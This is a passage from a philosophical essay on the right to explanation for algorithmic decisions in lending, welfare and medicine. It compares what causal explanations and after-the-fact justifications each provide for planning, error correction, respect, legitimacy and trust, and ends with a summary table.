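Vredenburgh thinks people need causal explanations in order to plan. These explanations describe what produces outcomes such as repayment across a population, whereas most explanation tools describe how a model reached one result. A lender might explain that borrowers with small debts relative to their income tend to repay because they can get through a bad month. It would also have to say what its own rule rewards, since a scoring system may favour one sign of financial health over another. Vredenburgh expects such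 explanations to discourage people from gaming the rules. For example, a university can climb a league table by building sports facilities that do little for its students, but one that knows what improves students' welfare can work on that instead.

She thinks people seldom need to know the motives behind a particular decision. A description of the general method is often enough to expose a mistake, as it was when Australia averaged welfare recipients' income. Motives are also hard to establish from a single case, so it works better to look for patterns and then demand a justification. American regulators treat it as a warning sign if an employer hires people from a protected group at less than about 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 white applicants and 35 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 70%, and the employer should have to defend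 its procedure.

Patterns take time to appear, though. A loan officer who refuses people because of their accents isn't following the lender's rule, so explaining the rule won't help the first few victims. Vredenburgh's view of motives is convincing for a large organisation that applies one model to everybody, but less so for a small branch where one person makes all the decisions.

#### The price in accuracy

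Vredenburgh expects the burden of providing explanations to be tolerable because they can be simpler than the model. A lender could let a complex model produce the scores and use a few high-level rules to explain its decisions. She would also give people free access to experts, some of them perhaps AI systems. After Indiana began automating decisions about welfare eligibility, a state senator complained that people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to call. Their caseworkers used to tell them which document or signature was missing. An expert who handles many such cases can also notice patterns that no individual would see.

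Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation. To be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers, whether people or AI, have to discover the right criteria instead of fixing them in advance. For example, a theatre director may recognise the right actor for a part without being able to list the criteria beforehand. If she had to choose by a list that others could check, she might cast the play worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that where institutions owe people a detailed explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

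How far this applies to lending is debatable. The lender knows in advance that it wants borrowers to repay, but it uses the model to find what predicts repayment. Suppose it explains the model's decisions by publishing simple rules that give the same answer for 95% of applicants. Then 50 of every 1,000 applicants would get an explanation that implies a different decision from the one they received. The lender could make all the explanations true by also using the simple rules to decide, but it would lose whatever accuracy the model had added.

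Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. When an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid an opaque procedure if people have no chance to understand how to meet its rules. For other benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations. Explanation hardly conflicts with accuracy when a statute defines the benefit, because the legislature has already fixed the criteria.

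### Planning around a decision

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), like *The Right to Explanation*, connects explanation with control over one's life. It argues that opacity can undermine people's autonomy by hiding important ways to affect an algorithm's results. This can remain a problem even after developers have addressed other worries about opaque systems. For example, a perfectly reliable credit model could still leave applicants not knowing what they could do to get a different result.

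The philosophers who devised Chemo reply that a justification gives better guidance. Suppose a bank's model penalises Sam for being Black. An accurate explanation of the model's output would cite his race, which he can't change. But if the banker accepts only recommendations that have a good justification, Sam just has to meet reasonable standards, such as a fairly good credit score and a job that pays enough. He doesn't need to know how to change the model's output, because the banker makes the decision.

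However, reasonable standards differ. In their own Bank Loan example, credit-score cut-offs of 660 and 720 would both be reasonable, and Sam's score is 680. He needs to know which cut-off this bank uses. If a letter tells him 720, and the banker really would approve him at 720, the letter is useful because it correctly describes the bank's rule. It then causally explains the bank's decision as well as defending it. If the system would still refuse him at 720 and give another respectable reason, he could spend a year raising his score for nothing.

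Knowing that you can't change something can also help. In Taylor's example, someone's health insurance request fails because of an existing medical condition. They can't remove the condition, but they can look for a different insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system. If Sam learned that the model counted his race against him, he could try another bank and complain about this one.

Even Vredenburgh's causal explanations wouldn't always be enough for planning. An applicant who saves three months' instalments is probably less likely to miss a payment, but if savings aren't among the model's inputs, the score will stay at 0.8. The score may also fall because a default stops counting as recent after 24 months, even if the applicant's finances haven't changed. Applicants need to know both what would change the lender's decision and what would help them repay. Giving them this information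 doesn't require defending the lender's rule, although people have less reason to plan years ahead if they can't get mistakes corrected along the way.

### Finding and correcting errors

The philosophers who devised Chemo pose a dilemma about challenging decisions. Dave, the cancer patient, learns that the system recommended palliative care partly because of his ethnicity. If this doesn't change his priorities, palliative care is still right for him and he has nothing to challenge. If it does, they think he is being as irrational as someone who changes his priorities because of a coin toss. Either way, they see no good reason to give him the information.

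The dilemma works only for someone who already knows that palliative care is right, but people usually look for errors because they don't know whether a decision was right. Suppose the refused applicant has never defaulted, and the two defaults on file belong to another customer. Without them the score would be about 0.45, and the lender would approve the loan. A program that writes justifications might defend the refusal by citing the applicant's low income. That fact is true and relevant, so the applicant would find nothing to correct.

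The applicant's low income does not make the refusal correct, because this lender approves other people with the same income and a score of 0.45 and so has no policy of refusing them. The wrong defaults would also stay on file and hurt the next application, so the applicant needs to be told that the lender believes they defaulted. If a justification must cite the facts that made the difference, it will contain that information, but only because it then includes a causal explanation.

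A causal explanation is also not enough when someone objects to the rule itself, for example because it doesn't account for the illness that caused the defaults. The lender can answer that objection only by defending its policy.

The philosophers are right that this applicant does not need the network's inner workings. A list of the facts the lender used and how they affected the result would reveal the wrong defaults. Searching the network for something like the surname penalty is an auditor's job.

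### Respect and consideration

Giving people reasons can also be a way of respecting them. The philosophers who devised Chemo trace the demand for fair procedures to the idea that a decision shouldn't be arbitrary from the point of view of the person it affects. On one reading, a good justification is enough, because someone who understands why a decision is right won't find it arbitrary. On another, the decision must not depend on irrelevant factors. As Bank Loan shows, a defence written afterwards by a second model can't establish that the decision didn't depend on them.

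In *What we informationally owe each other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham connect respect for autonomy with information. They consider systems that are opaque because they are complex, protected by patents or trade secrets, or deliberately obscured. If respect requires information about such systems, a lender may owe an applicant an account of how it used their data even when nobody doubts that the refusal was right.

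In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) look beyond transparency and explanation, arguing that decision-makers owe epistemic and practical duties of consideration to the people they decide about. A lender might fail in an epistemic duty by ignoring evidence of the applicant's illness, and in a practical duty by giving the applicant's interests no weight. Grant and colleagues think that automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate such duties, and that this is a weighty reason against using opaque systems.

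If respect requires consideration, a letter sent after the lender's decision can only be evidence that someone gave the case proper thought. A fluent justification from a program is poor evidence, because it could read the same if nobody had opened the file. An applicant who sent medical evidence therefore has an interest in a true account of what the lender did with it, and in a reply to the argument it supports.

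### Political legitimacy

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar starts from power, which he defines as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. AI can concentrate this power. For example, the head of the company that makes COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

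Lazar thinks that powerful institutions must normally pursue justified aims, exercise their power in the right way and have the authority to exercise it. Justifying a decision addresses only the first requirement. On Lazar's view, a state that always made good decisions would not be legitimate if its citizens couldn't possibly find out how it made them or who had authorised the state. Legitimacy depends partly on citizens' power to keep the state within limits, and they can't do that if they can't tell whether the state is exceeding those limits.

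Lazar illustrates authority with a town that appoints 1,000 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them tells you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. The computer did choose her, but she can't show it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority over you, and even an excellent argument for picking up the litter wouldn't give her that authority.

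Lazar's standard requires an institution to be able to tell the public which rules its system applied, what data the system learned from, whether it treated similar people alike and which people were responsible. The institution should also be able to say whether a tiny change in the input would have reversed the result. Lazar calls most of these normative explanations and uses "causal" for the role particular people played. But which rule a system applied and how easily its answer would have changed are facts about how it reached its decision. Citizens need those facts to judge whether the rule was proper.

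Self-determination is the ground that comes closest to requiring an understanding of the model itself. Lazar imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and does well by luck. Someone who makes the same choices but understands why they are right seems more self-determining. By analogy, a community governs itself less fully if it relies on models that even experts can't understand. The analogy is persuasive when applied to the general reasons behind public decisions, but a community can understand and endorse those reasons without tracing every circuit in the model.

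Lazar thinks institutions owe these explanations mainly to the political community. They don't have to explain every decision, so this duty doesn't entitle a refused applicant to a personal letter. But they must be able to explain their decisions when the public asks, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. If secrecy is essential, as with military systems, they can explain themselves to the public's representatives instead.

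The argument also applies more strongly to a welfare agency than to a private lender. Lazar distinguishes institutions that act in the public's name from companies that only operate with the public's permission. These companies must still be able to show that they have permission, but the other procedural standards may not apply to them.

The paper that introduces Chemo discusses fair procedure, planning, challenges to decisions, and trust, but not political legitimacy. Even if it is right about all four, it doesn't show that *every* reason for transparency is a reason for justifiability.

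### Trust and the red sports car

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust something without understanding it. Scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because medicines are tested in clinical trials, and regulators they consider credible check the results.

Understanding an algorithm also does not guarantee trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for managing a queue for donated organs. It gives the right weight to all the accepted factors, but it also reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Someone who learns how this algorithm works will trust it less.

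The example shows why people want transparency, and also that transparency doesn't make a system trustworthy. People are right to distrust this queue, and they can find the fault by reading the rule. Someone justifying one driver's low position might cite age and health without mentioning the car.

Finding the fault from the results would be much harder. Suppose the penalty cuts a patient's chance of getting an organ from 50% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,560 patients who drive red sports cars and as many who don't, which is more than any hospital is likely to have.

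Lazar accepts opaque tools more readily in medicine, where trials can test them, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. A lender, however, may profit from a rule that is bad for an applicant, so the applicant has more reason than a patient does to want an independent check on what the rule contains and a defence of its purpose.

The philosophers who devised Chemo think justifications increase trust in the people who use AI. They compare two equally reliable mechanics, only one of whom will refund you if the repair fails. They consider that mechanic more trustworthy because he is willing to take responsibility. Similarly, they think a doctor can take responsibility for following a system's advice only if the doctor can reflect on it critically, which a justification makes possible.

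### The person who signs off

Baum and colleagues thought that Herbert, the personnel manager, needed to know which considerations had influenced the hiring system. A loan officer can need the same kind of information. Suppose the officer sees a score of 0.8 and a medical letter showing that the applicant has recovered from the illness that led to the defaults. The officer estimates that this cuts the odds of another default to a third. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the new odds are 4/3 to 1, and the new probability is

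(4/3) / (4/3 + 1) ≈ 0.57

The adjusted figure is below the cut-off of 0.6, so the officer should approve the loan. But if the score already reflects the recovery, the officer is counting it twice and the figure should stay at 0.8. The officer can't determine which is true from a well-argued case for refusing, and has to know what information went into the score.

A list of inputs would probably be enough for this, so the officer doesn't need to understand the network's circuits. The officer can then correct the score, but to defend the decision, the officer also needs a reason to think that 0.6 is a sensible limit and that lending to this person would be right.

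### Those who reject the choice

Taylor would judge automated systems by their outcomes instead of requiring reasons for their decisions, but accepts that reasons often matter. Suppose a mortgage lender tells someone that their short loan history counted against them. The lender may use loan history because it shows whether people borrow responsibly, or only because it correlates with being rich, which would be less fair.

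Taylor doubts that opaque systems can reliably reveal even which factors made a difference to a decision, and thinks it may be incoherent to ask them for reasons. Companies have reasons of their own, and Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask an open company for them, but many companies keep theirs secret. Making all of those companies disclose their reasons would mean overhauling whole industries. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing how it happens. Taylor compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

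Judging outcomes is a good way to detect harm to large groups, as with the American health-care algorithm, though someone still has to decide which distribution is fair. It is therefore one way to test whether a whole policy is justified. It is much less helpful to an applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's defaults, or to one who wants to know what to change. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well judging outcomes can serve aims such as protecting individual autonomy.

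According to Babic and colleagues, Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that people should demand an explanation of the decision itself, not of the doctor or algorithm that made it. Babic and colleagues see their own idea of justifiability as a way to provide that explanation. Robbins also described a "Catch 22": if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they don't need machine learning.

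Babic and colleagues disagree. A law school might decide that only college grades and admission-test scores should count, and still need a model to find the best way to combine them. But a rejected candidate with excellent grades and a poor test score would need to know the weights to understand the result. Agreeing on which considerations are acceptable wouldn't remove the need for a causal explanation.

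Karlan and Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation as often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes. Someone could agree with them and still defend narrower duties. For example, a lender might owe every refused applicant a list of the personal facts that mattered most, because the applicant may be the only person who can spot a false one. The lender could have this duty without having to explain to anybody how its network works.

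The table lists what each ground requires. Information is causal here if it concerns how decisions come about, whether or not getting it means looking inside the model.

| Ground | Causal explanation it demands | Justification it demands | Is a justification alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a say in the rules | What the current or proposed rule is | The main reasons for the rule | Nearly, if it states the rule accurately |
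| Holding decision-makers to account | How the institution applied the rule, and what produced any suspicious pattern | Why the rule is appropriate and applies here | No |
| Planning | What would change the decision, and what helps to bring about outcomes such as repayment | Little | No |
| Correcting errors | Which facts and calculations made the difference | A defence of the rule, if the person objects to it | Only if it cites the facts that made the difference |
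| Respect | What the decision-maker did with the person's evidence | A reply to the person's arguments | No |
| Political legitimacy | Which rules, data and people were involved, and who authorised them | Why those rules and aims are proper ones | No |
| Trust | Evidence that the system is reliable and contains no unacceptable factor | Why its aims are acceptable | Sometimes, if independent checks supply the rest |
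| Responsibility of the person who signs off | What information the output already reflects | Why acting on it is right in this case | No |
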